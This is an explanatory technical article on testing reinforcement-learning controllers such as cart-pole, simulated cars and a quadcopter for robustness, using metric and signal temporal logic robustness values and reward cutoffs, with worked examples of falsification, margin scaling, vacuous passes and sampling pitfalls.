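# Testing the robustness of reinforcement-learning controllers against temporal-logic and reward specifications

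## What is tested and what a test needs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers, programs that read measurements from a physical system such as a robot or a car and choose its next action. Training usually happens in a simulator, and a controller that scores well there can still act unsafely when friction, sensor noise or starting conditions change. Engineers test robustness to find such failures before the controller runs on real hardware. The tester defines failure using either a formula in a temporal logic (a formal language for conditions over time) or a cutoff on reward, then searches for conditions that cause a failure.

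### The controller and its loop

The field's standard small example is cart-pole. An unpowered joint connects a pole to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, part of an open-source library of simulated tasks, gives the controller four numbers at every step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins within about 3 degrees of vertical. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets more than 2.4 m from the centre, or after 500 steps. OCaml's *package fehu*, which copies Gymnasium's parameters, lists the physical constants: a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole 1 m long, a push of 10 newtons and a time step of 0.02 seconds, which makes a full run 10 seconds long.

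Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over initial states, and a reward function. In cart-pole, the state is the four numbers and the actions are the two pushes. The transition function describes the physics by giving the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, also called a controller here, is a function from states to actions. Applying a policy in an MDP from a starting state produces a run (or trajectory), the sequence of states and actions from start to end.

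Real sensors rarely measure the full state, so *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable MDP, which adds a sensor model between the state and the controller. The controller then acts on an estimate of the state.

The total reward in one run is its return. Cart-pole gives a reward of 1 for every step, so a full run returns 500. Training usually maximises a slightly different quantity, the expected discounted return

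J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, E an average over runs, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discount matters more than it looks. With γ at 0.99, a full 500-step run has a discounted return of 99.3. A run in which the pole falls at step 310 has 95.6. The fall costs less than 4 percent of the quantity that training maximises, although for anyone standing next to the machine it is the only thing that happened.

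The controller and the system form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy therefore shapes the distribution of states it meets. A slightly wrong push leaves the pole at a slightly unusual angle, which appeared less often in training, so the next push may be worse. Because errors compound in this way, a policy can be stable against small input errors at every step and still end in an unsafe state. A tester therefore has to examine the controller and the system together, over whole runs.

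### Why a good training score does not settle safety

A training score measures performance under training conditions, which are often very narrow. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) observed in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly train and score a controller on one fixed environment. The controller can overfit to that environment. A cart-pole controller, for example, may rely on a particular pole mass or push force without anyone noticing, because neither ever varies.

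To measure the effect, Packer and colleagues built three versions each of cart-pole and five other tasks. One kept every physical parameter at its default, one drew the parameters at random from intervals around the defaults, and one drew them from more extreme intervals on either side. *Network Randomization* (2019), which follows the same design, gives the extreme intervals for cart-pole as 1 to 5 or 15 to 20 newtons for the push (default 10) and 0.01 to 0.05 or 0.5 to 1 kg for the pole's mass (default 0.1). Packer and colleagues found that controllers trained on varied conditions coped fairly well with similar variations but less well with conditions outside the training range. Surprisingly, two standard training algorithms generalised better overall than variants that other researchers had designed to improve generalisation. This is a good reason to test a controller even if it was trained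 for robustness.

Training can also start from a narrow range of states. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) trained a cart-pole controller on a platform extending 2.4 m to each side, and every run started with the cart almost motionless near the centre. It then examined the controller on larger platforms, where the controller receives positions that it never received in training. The training score does not measure how the controller behaves at those positions.

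The simulator also models the real machine imperfectly. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a given policy's expected return between the two, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but a policy that withstands the differences will still transfer. Testers should interpret the performance gap carefully because it compares two averages and can be close to zero even when one run in a thousand ends in a crash.

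Some causes are mundane. Friction is hard to measure and drifts as parts wear. Motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load and with age, and simulators rarely model batteries. A cart that gets 10 newtons per push in simulation might get 8 from a worn battery. Training can make matters worse, because a policy may earn a high return by exploiting an error in the simulator, and such a policy can be dangerous on a real robot.

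*Physical AI* (2026) sorts the gaps into four kinds: in the dynamics, the observations, the distribution of situations, and the objective. Its example of a gap in the objective is a robot that inserts a part to the right depth, so the simulator records a success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The physics may be fine, but the definition of success is wrong, and a test that uses the same definition will also count the insertion as a success.

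Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Under the default settings, the controller keeps the car between the boundaries in every run they plot. They then change two parameters that govern how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. With the same controller, the car now drives erratically and crosses a boundary.

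### The four parts of a test

Finding such a case on purpose requires a simulator with adjustable parameters, a range of conditions, a specification, and a search method. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) connect these in a loop in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*. The search method chooses conditions, the simulator produces a run, a monitor checks the run against the specification, and the search method uses the result to choose the next conditions.

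The adjustable parameters determine which failures the test can find. If sensor delay is not among them, the test cannot find a failure caused by it. Zhang and colleagues treat each setting of the parameters as its own MDP, with its own transition function and initial states, and call a change from the nominal setting a deviation. The four adjustable parameters in their cart-pole benchmark are the cart's mass, the pole's mass, the pole's length, and the force of each push.

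The range sets how far each parameter may vary. Ghosh and colleagues centre it on the values used in training. They reason that a simulator's parameters are estimates of the true ones, so a failure near those values could occur in the real system. For mountain-car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, they vary five quantities: starting position, starting velocity, goal location, top speed and engine power. A range that is too wide produces failures of little use to the engineer, such as dropping a pole that is too heavy for any controller to balance.

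The specification is a precise condition that a run must meet to pass. For cart-pole, it might require the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 m of the centre for 10 seconds. Each of the two inequalities is a predicate. The specification is much more useful if it also gives a number for how close the run came to failing, because the search method (random sampling, an evolutionary algorithm, or a statistical model of the simulator) can then distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass.

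Here is one run on its way to a verdict, with invented figures. The search method proposes a pole of 0.4 kg and a push of 8 newtons. The simulator runs the controller under these conditions and records the states. At step 310, or 6.2 seconds, the pole reaches 12.6 degrees and the run stops. The cart was never more than 1.8 m from the centre. To compare degrees with metres, the monitor divides each margin by its limit:

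- pole: (12 − 12.6) / 12 = −0.05
- cart: (2.4 − 1.8) / 2.4 = 0.25

Both predicates have to hold, so the result is the smaller number, −0.05, and the run fails. Under default conditions, the same controller might reach 3 degrees and 0.6 m at worst, which gives 0.75 for both margins and a pass. Without division by the limits, the variable with the largest numerical values can dominate the result, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

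The failed run and the conditions that produced it form a counterexample. The tester should save all of it, including the starting state and any random seed, so that someone else can reproduce the fall. If the run had passed, the tester would have used the search method to choose new conditions and run the simulation again, until a run failed or the tester reached the simulation limit.

### Falsification and verification

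Falsification is the name for this kind of search, in which the tester tries to find a run that violates the specification. Verification means trying to prove that no such run exists. One counterexample proves that the controller violates its specification in the simulator, but a search that finds none provides no guarantee, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

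Random testing can miss the failures of a faulty controller. Ghosh and colleagues tested a controller for a simulated robot arm ten times, each time with 200 randomly chosen conditions. In three of the ten repetitions they found no failures, although their guided search found some in the same controller.

Verification requires a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, and any errors in the model carry over to the proof. It also scales badly because a proof must account for every possible execution. Falsification treats the system as a black box, so it only needs to run the simulator and observe the output. According to Corso and colleagues, this is often the only feasible option for large systems.

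Ghosh and colleagues prove that their search can also, under certain conditions, certify the whole range of parameters with high probability. The proof assumes that each predicate varies smoothly with the parameters, within a known bound. If the controller's behaviour changes abruptly at some pole mass, this assumption may fail, which would invalidate the certificate.

A counterexample also doesn't show how often the failure would occur. Corso and colleagues list two further tasks that address this: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Unlike plain falsification, both require a model of how likely each condition is in the real world.

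### Two senses of "robustness"

The word "robustness" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions. Engineers call a controller robust if it keeps working when conditions change. Logicians use the word for the numerical margin by which a single run satisfies or violates a formula. The −0.05 and 0.75 above are robustness values in this second sense. In a simpler example from Zhang and colleagues, if the formula requires a signal to be above 3 and the signal is 5, the robustness value is 2.

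A high robustness value on one run is weak evidence that the controller is robust. The controller that scored 0.75 under default conditions dropped a heavier pole. Zhang and colleagues call the first sense of robustness "tolerance" and define it using the second. A controller tolerates a deviation if every run under that deviation has a robustness value of zero or more, and its tolerance is the largest set of deviations for which this holds. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, count a value of exactly zero as a violation.

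A tester takes the steps in this order:

1. Write the specification, as a formula in metric temporal logic or as a condition on reward.
2. If reward is to stand in for safety, check that low return and unsafe behaviour actually go together.
3. Set the limits that training enforces and the limits whose breach counts as a failure in the test.
4. Search the range of conditions for a run that violates the specification.
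5. Measure how far conditions can move from those of training before violations begin.
6. Read the result, and decide whether to retrain the controller, restrict its use or test further.

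## Writing a safety requirement in metric temporal logic

Most safety requirements start as an English sentence, such as "whenever the gap is below 10 m, speed must fall below 5 m/s within 3 s" for a car that follows another. Before a program can check this, somebody must decide which signals to read, which comparisons to make, and over what stretch of time. Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a notation for those decisions. Ron Koymans published it in 1990 to specify real-time systems. Older temporal logics could express the order of events, for example that a reply eventually follows a request. Koymans added a way to measure the time between events, so a formula can also set a deadline for the reply.

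### From a sentence to a formula

The basic parts of a formula are its predicates. The sentence about the car contains two, gap < 10 and speed < 5. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) combine them. An arrow is short for one such combination: φ → ψ, "if φ then ψ", means ¬φ ∨ ψ, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas. The temporal operators bring in time. Each has a window [a,b], in seconds counted from the current moment:

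- □[a,b] φ, "always": φ is true at every moment in the window.
- ◇[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ is true at some moment in the window.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ is true at some moment in the window, and φ is true at every moment before that.

An operator without a window covers the rest of the run. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) builds the whole language from predicates, ¬, ∨ and U, because ◇φ is the same as "true U φ" and □φ the same as ¬◇¬φ. A formula is true or false at each moment of a run, and the run passes if the formula is true at time 0.

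The sentence about the car becomes

□[0,3] ( gap < 10 → ◇[0,3] speed < 5 )

The outer operator checks the rule at every moment from 0 to 3 seconds. The inner window moves with the check, so at t = 2 it runs from 2 to 5 seconds.

Writing the formula forces decisions that the English left open. Under this formula, a car already doing 4 m/s complies, because the inner window starts at 0. The car may also speed up again, as long as it drops below 5 m/s at least once in every 3 seconds while the gap stays short, which is probably not what whoever wrote the requirement wanted. Replacing the inner part with ◇[0,3] □[0,2] speed < 5 would make the car stay below 5 m/s for 2 seconds. Choosing between these versions requires knowledge of the car.

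Many papers on learned controllers instead use signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) describes STL as combining the operators of a version of MTL that forbids zero-length windows with predicates that are inequalities on real-valued signals. Fainekos and Pappas keep the name MTL but let each predicate stand for a set of signal values. The two approaches are nearly equivalent, so a tester can usually read a formula from one literature as a formula in the other.

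### The robustness value

A yes/no verdict hides a lot. Fainekos and Pappas plot two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably. The other barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. To separate such cases, they measure how far a run is from the nearest run with the opposite verdict. Computing that distance directly is impractical, so they estimate it from the predicates upwards. Donzé and Maler restate the rules for STL. Writing ρ for the robustness value:

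- A predicate f(x) > 0 has the value f(x) at that moment. For speed < 5 this is 5 − speed.
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ) = the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(□[a,b] φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the window
- ρ(◇[a,b] φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) in the window
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ) = the largest value, over all moments t′ in the window, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) before t′

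"Always" has the same rule as "and" because it is a chain of "and"s, one for each moment. Likewise, "eventually" is a chain of "or"s. An implication φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its value is max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)).

Here is the car formula on a run with one sample per second.

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap (m) | 14 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| speed (m/s) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
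| not (gap < 10): gap − 10 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| speed < 5: 5 − speed | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ◇[0,3] speed < 5 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | | | |
| whole implication | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | | | |

The "eventually" row takes the largest of the speed margins at the current second and the next three. At t = 0 these are −7, −5, −3 and −1, so the value is −1. At t = 1 the window includes the first positive margin. The last row takes the larger of the gap margin and the "eventually" value. The outer "always" takes the smallest number in that row, so the run passes with a robustness value of 1.

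Suppose the driver had braked later and the speeds had been 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5.5 and 3. At t = 2 the gap is already short, and the best speed margin in the following 3 seconds is −0.5. The value of the implication is then max(−1, −0.5) = −0.5. This is the smallest value in its row, so the run fails by half a metre per second. The table also shows where the run fails, which helps whoever has to fix the controller.

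Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a run has a robustness value of 1, any other run whose signals differ from it by less than 1 at every moment gets the same verdict. The original run would violate the requirement at t = 1 only if the gap were more than 1 m shorter and the speed at t = 4 were at least 1 m/s higher. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) contains a related theorem for STL: if the predicates don't change abruptly when the signals change slightly, neither does the value. For predicates like these, an error of 0.1 in the recorded signals shifts the value by at most 0.1.

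This covers errors in the recording, not errors in the controller's input. If a faulty sensor gives the controller a gap that is 0.5 m too long, the controller brakes later and the whole run changes, possibly by much more than that.

The recursive value can also understate the true distance. For example, a signal that stays at 0 satisfies the rule "always, either −1 < x < 2 or −2 < x < 1". Any signal that stays between −2 and 2 also passes, so the true distance is 2, but the recursive rules give max(1, 1) = 1. For a run that passes, the value is exact when the formula uses only "and" and "always" (with ¬ only on predicates). A value of exactly 0 does not show whether the run passes, because it puts the run on the boundary without indicating whether the boundary satisfies the formula. Papers differ on whether 0 is a pass, so a test report should state its convention.

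MTL and STL treat predicates slightly differently. Fainekos and Pappas use the distance from the signal to the edge of the permitted set, whereas STL uses whatever function the predicate is written with. At 4 m/s, "speed < 5" has a margin of 1 in both. Writing the same limit as speed² < 25 gives an STL margin of 25 − 16 = 9, with no change in safety. Two STL values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula, written in the same way.

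Existing tools can do this arithmetic. Fainekos and Pappas distribute their algorithm in the TaLiRo toolbox, and *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) points to Breach, which has a fast algorithm for STL.

### Formulas from published tests

Published safety formulas are often very short. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, test a car on a single motorway lane against

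□( ¬collision ∧ ¬reverse )

so the car must never hit the vehicle ahead and never drive backwards. They score predicates by distance, which lets the value separate a near miss from a wide gap. A bare true/false collision flag could not do that. Wang and colleagues also mention a harder traffic rule, against overtaking on the right except in congestion. It involves a sequence of events (behind, then alongside on the right, then ahead), which nested "eventually" operators can express.

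For CarRun, the simulated car from the previous section that has to stay between two boundaries, Zhang and colleagues use

□( |y_pos| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂ )

where y_pos is the sideways position, v the speed, and C₁ and C₂ the limits. The value is the smallest margin to either limit at any moment of the run.

A formula can also describe an attacker's goal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) train one car to cause accidents among other cars. Their formula requires that some pair of victims eventually comes closer together than the safe distance and that the attacker always stays safe. A positive value means that the attack worked, which is the opposite of what it means for a safety requirement. This is easy to get wrong when copying a formula from a paper into a tool.

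The most detailed formulas come from Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*. Their controllers steer a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a quadcopter that weighs 28 grams. The controller receives a commanded rate of rotation q and has to bring the actual rate x to it. The command jumps from one constant level to another. In English, the requirements are what any control engineer would ask for: get there quickly, don't overshoot, and settle close to the target. The formulas, slightly simplified, are

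- overshoot: new_level ∧ up → □[0,0.25] ( x − q < 10% of the step )
- offset: new_level → □[0.25,0.5] ( |x − q| < 5% of the step )
- rising time: the time from new_level until |x − q| < 5% of q, with a limit of 0.5 s

A mirrored formula covers overshoot on downward steps. The condition new_level is also a formula, which is true when the command will vary by less than 0.005 over the next half second and this was not yet the case 0.01 seconds earlier. For example, if the command jumps from 0 to 0.4 radians per second, the rotation may not exceed 0.44 in the first quarter second and must stay between 0.38 and 0.42 in the next quarter second.

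Because a program could check the formulas, Bernini and colleagues could compare many controllers. They trained 240 combinations of algorithm, network size and inputs, saved each one 30 times during training, and tested every saved version on 100 command sequences. The table compares the best controller trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with PID2, a conventional hand-tuned controller. The first three columns give the percentage of command levels at which the controller met each requirement. The last gives the largest overshoot in each episode as a percentage of the step, averaged over episodes.

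| Controller and conditions | Rising time met | Offset met | Overshoot met | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID2, normal | 70.5 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| SAC, normal | 97.4 | 99.5 | 96.6 | 6.2 |
| SAC, wind gusts up to 10 m/s | 98.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 3.8 |
| PID2, one motor down to 80% power | 58.2 | 2.9 | 94.0 | 58.5 |
| SAC, one motor down to 80% power | 94.2 | 81.6 | 92.9 | 81.3 |

Someone who used only the overshoot formula would have picked the wrong controller, because PID2 has a perfect overshoot score in normal conditions. It gets this score mainly because it is slow. It seldom settles near the target within half a second, so it has little chance to overshoot.

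With a weak motor, the largest overshoot grew from 6 to 81 percent of the step, even though Bernini and colleagues conclude that the best networks lose very little performance and the pass rates for rising time and overshoot support that. A pass rate counts small and large violations alike, so it loses the information about their size that a robustness value would have kept. Training with motor failures did not help. The SAC controller trained with them met the offset requirement at 79.0 percent of levels, slightly fewer than the one trained without them.

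### Margins in different units

The monitor in the earlier cart-pole example divided each margin by its limit before taking the minimum. Suppose it had skipped the division on a run where the pole's angle had a margin of 3 degrees and the cart's position had a margin of 0.1 m. The minimum would be 0.1, from the cart, and the pole's margin could shrink from 3 degrees to 0.2 without changing it.

Dividing each margin by its limit gives 3/12 = 0.25 for the pole and 0.1/2.4 = 0.04 for the cart, so the cart is indeed closer to failure. With margins of 0.5 degrees and 0.4 m, scaling changes the result. The raw minimum is 0.4, from the cart, but the scaled margins are 0.04 for the pole and 0.17 for the cart, so the pole is closer to failure. Where the limit is zero, as in "speed must not go below 0", the tester can divide by the signal's normal range instead. The value of 1 in the gap-and-speed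 run also mixes units, metres with metres per second. Dividing the gap margin by 10 m and the speed margin by 5 m/s gives a scaled value of 0.2.

An "or" can hide a margin just as well. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem and gives the example

□[0,30] ( rpm > 4000 → speed > 20 )

with the value max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20) at each moment. At 3,900 rpm and a speed of 30, the two terms are 100 and 10, and the value is 100. Lowering the speed to 21 brings the car much closer to a violation but leaves the value at 100, so a search that follows the value has no reason to try it. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) identifies the same problem as the main obstacle for existing search tools on a car model that outputs engine speed, road speed and gear.

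Mixed units also make the ranking of failures unreliable. Ghosh and colleagues treat a lower value as a more dangerous failure. One of their rules is that a quadcopter with less than 30 percent battery must fly below 3 m, and its value is max(battery − 0.3, 3 − height). With the battery at 25 percent, a height of 4 m gives max(−0.05, −1) = −0.05. A height of 40 m also gives −0.05, so the two failures rank as equally dangerous. Scaling the two terms helps, as does fitting a separate statistical model to each predicate during the search.

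### Requirements that pass because nothing happened

An implication is true whenever its condition is false. If the gap stays at 14 m for the whole run, the car formula passes at any speed. At 30 m/s, its value is max(4, −25) = 4, which is better than the braking car's 1. This is usually called vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" in 1994. The paper's standard example is the rule that every request gets an acknowledgement, which any system satisfies if it never produces a request.

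A vacuous pass looks the same as a real one in a list of results, so the tester has to check for it separately. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) does this with a second formula, which is true when the condition never occurs. For the car it is □[0,3] ¬(gap < 10). A run that satisfies this second formula does not test the first. The braking run above violates it at t = 2, so its pass is not vacuous. If a thousand runs pass but the gap falls below 10 in only three of them, only those three test the requirement.

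Discarding vacuous runs still leaves the problem of finding better ones. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses rules for ships at sea. One rule applies only when another vessel is on course for a possible collision and the encounter persists, so two ships that never meet satisfy it vacuously. When the rule applies, the ship that must give way has to change course within a set time, and the risk has to be over within twice that time.

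Müller and colleagues therefore replace the single value with two, using a variant called interface-aware STL. The first measures how far the run is from triggering the condition, and the second measures how well the ship meets the obligation once the condition holds. Their search reduces the first value until an encounter occurs, then reduces the second until the ship breaks the rule. They add a large constant to the score of every vacuous run, so that any run with an encounter ranks as more promising than any run without one. For the braking car, separate scoring would leave out t = 0 and t = 1, when the gap was still long, and give a speed margin of 2 m/s at t = 2 and t = 3.

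### Breaches between samples

A simulator records states at intervals, and a signal can cross a limit and return between two recorded states. The neural quadcopter controllers, for instance, produce very short spikes of overshoot.

Fainekos and Pappas give a bound on what sampling can hide. Let E be the most that any signal can change in one sampling step. Then

sampled value − E ≤ true value ≤ sampled value + E

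provided the samples are evenly spaced, the ends of every window fall on samples, and the run is long enough. In the car example the gap could close at up to 12 m/s if the car ahead were standing still. At one sample per second E is then at least 12, and a sampled value of 1 proves nothing about the moments in between. At one sample every 0.02 seconds the gap can change by 0.24 m and, with braking of at most 10 m/s², the speed by 0.2 m/s. If the sampled value is still 1, the true value is at least 0.76 and the pass is genuine.

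The remedy is to sample faster, or to accept a pass only when the value exceeds E. Simulators tend to compute more states than the controller uses, so faster sampling often requires no extra simulation, and a monitor should check all the computed states. For example, Bernini and colleagues update the controls every 0.03 seconds but simulate the physics every 0.01 seconds.

Sparse sampling can also make an "always" formula pass because no sample falls inside its window. The formula's value is then plus infinity. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by keeping the sampling step below a third of the shortest window.

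### Runs that end too soon

Training environments usually stop an episode early, at a crash or a step limit, and the formula may depend on data from after that point. Suppose the braking run had stopped at t = 3. The recorded speeds would be 12, 10, 8 and 6, and the "eventually" at t = 2 would cover only the margins −3 and −1. The result would be −1, which counts as a violation even though the car was about to comply.

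An "always" rule can instead pass when it should fail. Fainekos and Pappas apply the rule □[2.2,4.2] φ to a run that lasts 2.4 seconds, with the last sample at 2.0 seconds. The window contains no samples, so the run passes regardless of what happened in its last 0.2 seconds.

The tester can calculate the required length of a run in advance by adding the upper limits of the nested operators' time windows. The car formula needs 3 + 3 = 6 seconds, so the check stops at t = 3 on a run recorded up to t = 6. If the environment cannot run that long, the tester can check fewer starting moments or record the verdict as undecided. Some tools fill in the missing values without warning. The logic of Bernini and colleagues, for example, holds the last recorded value forever, so a car that was at 6 m/s when the recording stopped would be treated as staying at 6 m/s and would fail the check.

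Crashes need a separate predicate. A car that hits the one in front and stops dead still satisfies the formula, because its speed drops to 0, which is below 5 m/s, well within 3 seconds. Adding "∧ □ gap > 0" fixes this, and the monitor should evaluate it on the state at the moment of impact, before the environment resets.

### Other ways to compute the margin

Even with good units and long runs, the minimum and maximum discard information, and several researchers have proposed replacements.

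One weakness of the robustness value is that it can miss differences in timing. Donzé and Maler show three signals that satisfy "x is positive at some moment in the window" with the same robustness value, although the first is positive for most of the window, the second has one brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) makes the same point with a car that must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds. Time robustness instead measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes.

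Delaying the braking car's speeds by one second, to 12, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3, leaves the ordinary value at 1, although the car now slows down at the last permitted moment. Delaying them by another second drops the value straight to −1. A tester who is worried about sensor or actuator delay should therefore compute the time margin as well.

The other weakness matters mostly for training and search. When several predicates have to hold, only the worst one affects the minimum, so improving the others earns nothing. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They discuss an existing alternative based on arithmetic and geometric means. If all M margins are positive, it is

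( (1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂) … (1 + ρ_M) )^(1/M) − 1

Five margins of 1 give 1, while one margin of 1 and five of 10 give about 7.3. The minimum is 1 in both cases. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) also replaces the minimum and maximum with averages. Both approaches still require scaling, because an average of degrees and metres is no more meaningful than a minimum of them.

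Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no rule for "and" can have three desirable properties at once: a sign that always matches the verdict, the value ρ whenever every margin equals ρ, and smoothness everywhere. If one margin is 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because any decrease in the zero margin would flip the verdict. The slope at (0, 0) is therefore zero along both axes. If the rule were smooth, raising both margins from 0 to a tiny ε would then leave the result at 0 to first order, but the second property requires it to be ε.

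Every smooth version has to give something up. In many of them, the sign no longer always matches the verdict, so a run can violate the requirement and still get a positive number. These versions may work well as a training signal or for guiding a search, but the pass or fail verdict should be computed with the ordinary minimum and maximum.

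## Writing the requirement as a condition on reward

A tester can use the score that the simulator already computes and fail any run whose return is too low, instead of writing a formula. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) call this a reward fault and distinguish it from a functional fault, in which the run reaches a state that breaks a requirement, such as a collision. In their example, a car drives on a motorway for up to 10 seconds and earns +1 for every time step above 60 mph and −1 for every step below. With a cutoff of 100, driving at 25 mph is a reward fault, although the car hits nothing.

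### Return as a predicate

The logic of the previous section can express a cutoff on return. Ghosh and colleagues let any smooth real-valued function of a whole run serve as a predicate, and they use one for the total rotation of a robot arm. Return is also a total over a run. If R is the return and c the cutoff, the predicate is R − c > 0 and its robustness value is R − c. A cart-pole run that returns 310 against a cutoff of 475 has a robustness value of −165.

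An "and" can join this predicate to the safety limits:

R > 475 ∧ □( |angle| < 12 ∧ |position| < 2.4 )

The scaling of the reward margin determines whether the minimum of the two margins reflects how far the pole swung. Every full cart-pole run returns 500, so dividing the reward margin by its limit gives 25/475 = 0.05, whether the pole swung to 3 degrees or to 11. The pole's margins in those two runs are 0.75 and 0.08, but the minimum is 0.05 both times, so a search scores the runs equally. Dividing the reward margin by 25, the difference between the maximum return and the cutoff, gives every full run a reward margin of 1, and the minimum is then the pole's margin. If a search uses only the reward margin, all full runs score the same, so the scores can't guide it towards a failure until a pole falls.

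Temporal operators need a value at every moment. The running total R(t), the reward collected up to time t, can provide one. The formula □ R(t) > −50 then requires the total to stay above −50 throughout the run, so a run that drops to −50 fails even if it ends with a good return. *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (2021) describes this method and adds a predicate for the total over a moving window, such as the reward earned in the past second. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator that counts the steps on which a property holds and compares the count with a threshold. Cart-pole's return is such a count, because each step earns 1.

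*Temporal specifications with accumulative values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) shows that adding running totals to a standard temporal logic makes model checking undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Testers can ignore this result because a monitor only has to add up the rewards of one finished run.

### One cutoff, four conditions

A cutoff of 475 means little until the tester decides what to compare with it. People often confuse these four conditions:

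- **One run:** R ≥ c in every run.
- **Average:** the mean return over N runs is at least c.
- **Drop:** the mean return under changed conditions is at most d below the mean under normal conditions.
- **Running total:** R(t) ≥ c at a given time t.

Suppose a cart-pole controller completes all 100 runs under normal conditions. With a worn battery it completes 90, and in the other ten the pole falls at steps 180, 200, 220, 240, 260, 270, 280, 290, 320 and 340. The mean return is then (90 × 500 + 2,600) / 100 = 476.

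| Condition | Verdict with the worn battery |
|---|---|
| Every run returns at least 475 | Fail: ten runs fall short |
| The average is at least 475 | Pass, at 476 |
| The average drops by at most 5 percent | Pass: 500 to 476 is 4.8 percent |
| Every run has collected 250 by step 250 | Fail: four runs fall short |

The controller's average reward meets the cutoff even though it drops the pole in a tenth of the runs. A cutoff of 475 permits a mean loss of 25 steps per run, so a controller would also pass if five runs in a hundred failed at step 10 and the rest succeeded, or if every run ended in a fall at step 480. A single run can also change the verdict. If one more run had ended at step 260, the mean would have been 473.6 and the controller would have failed.

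A cutoff of 475 on each run also accepts a run in which the pole falls at step 480. Raising the cutoff to 500 rules out every fall except one on the last step, which still returns 500 because Gymnasium gives the reward even for the step on which the pole falls.

The drop condition measures robustness separately from competence. A controller that averages 300 normally and 290 with a worn battery loses only 3.3 percent and passes, although it is poor in both settings, so a limit on the drop should be combined with a minimum reward.

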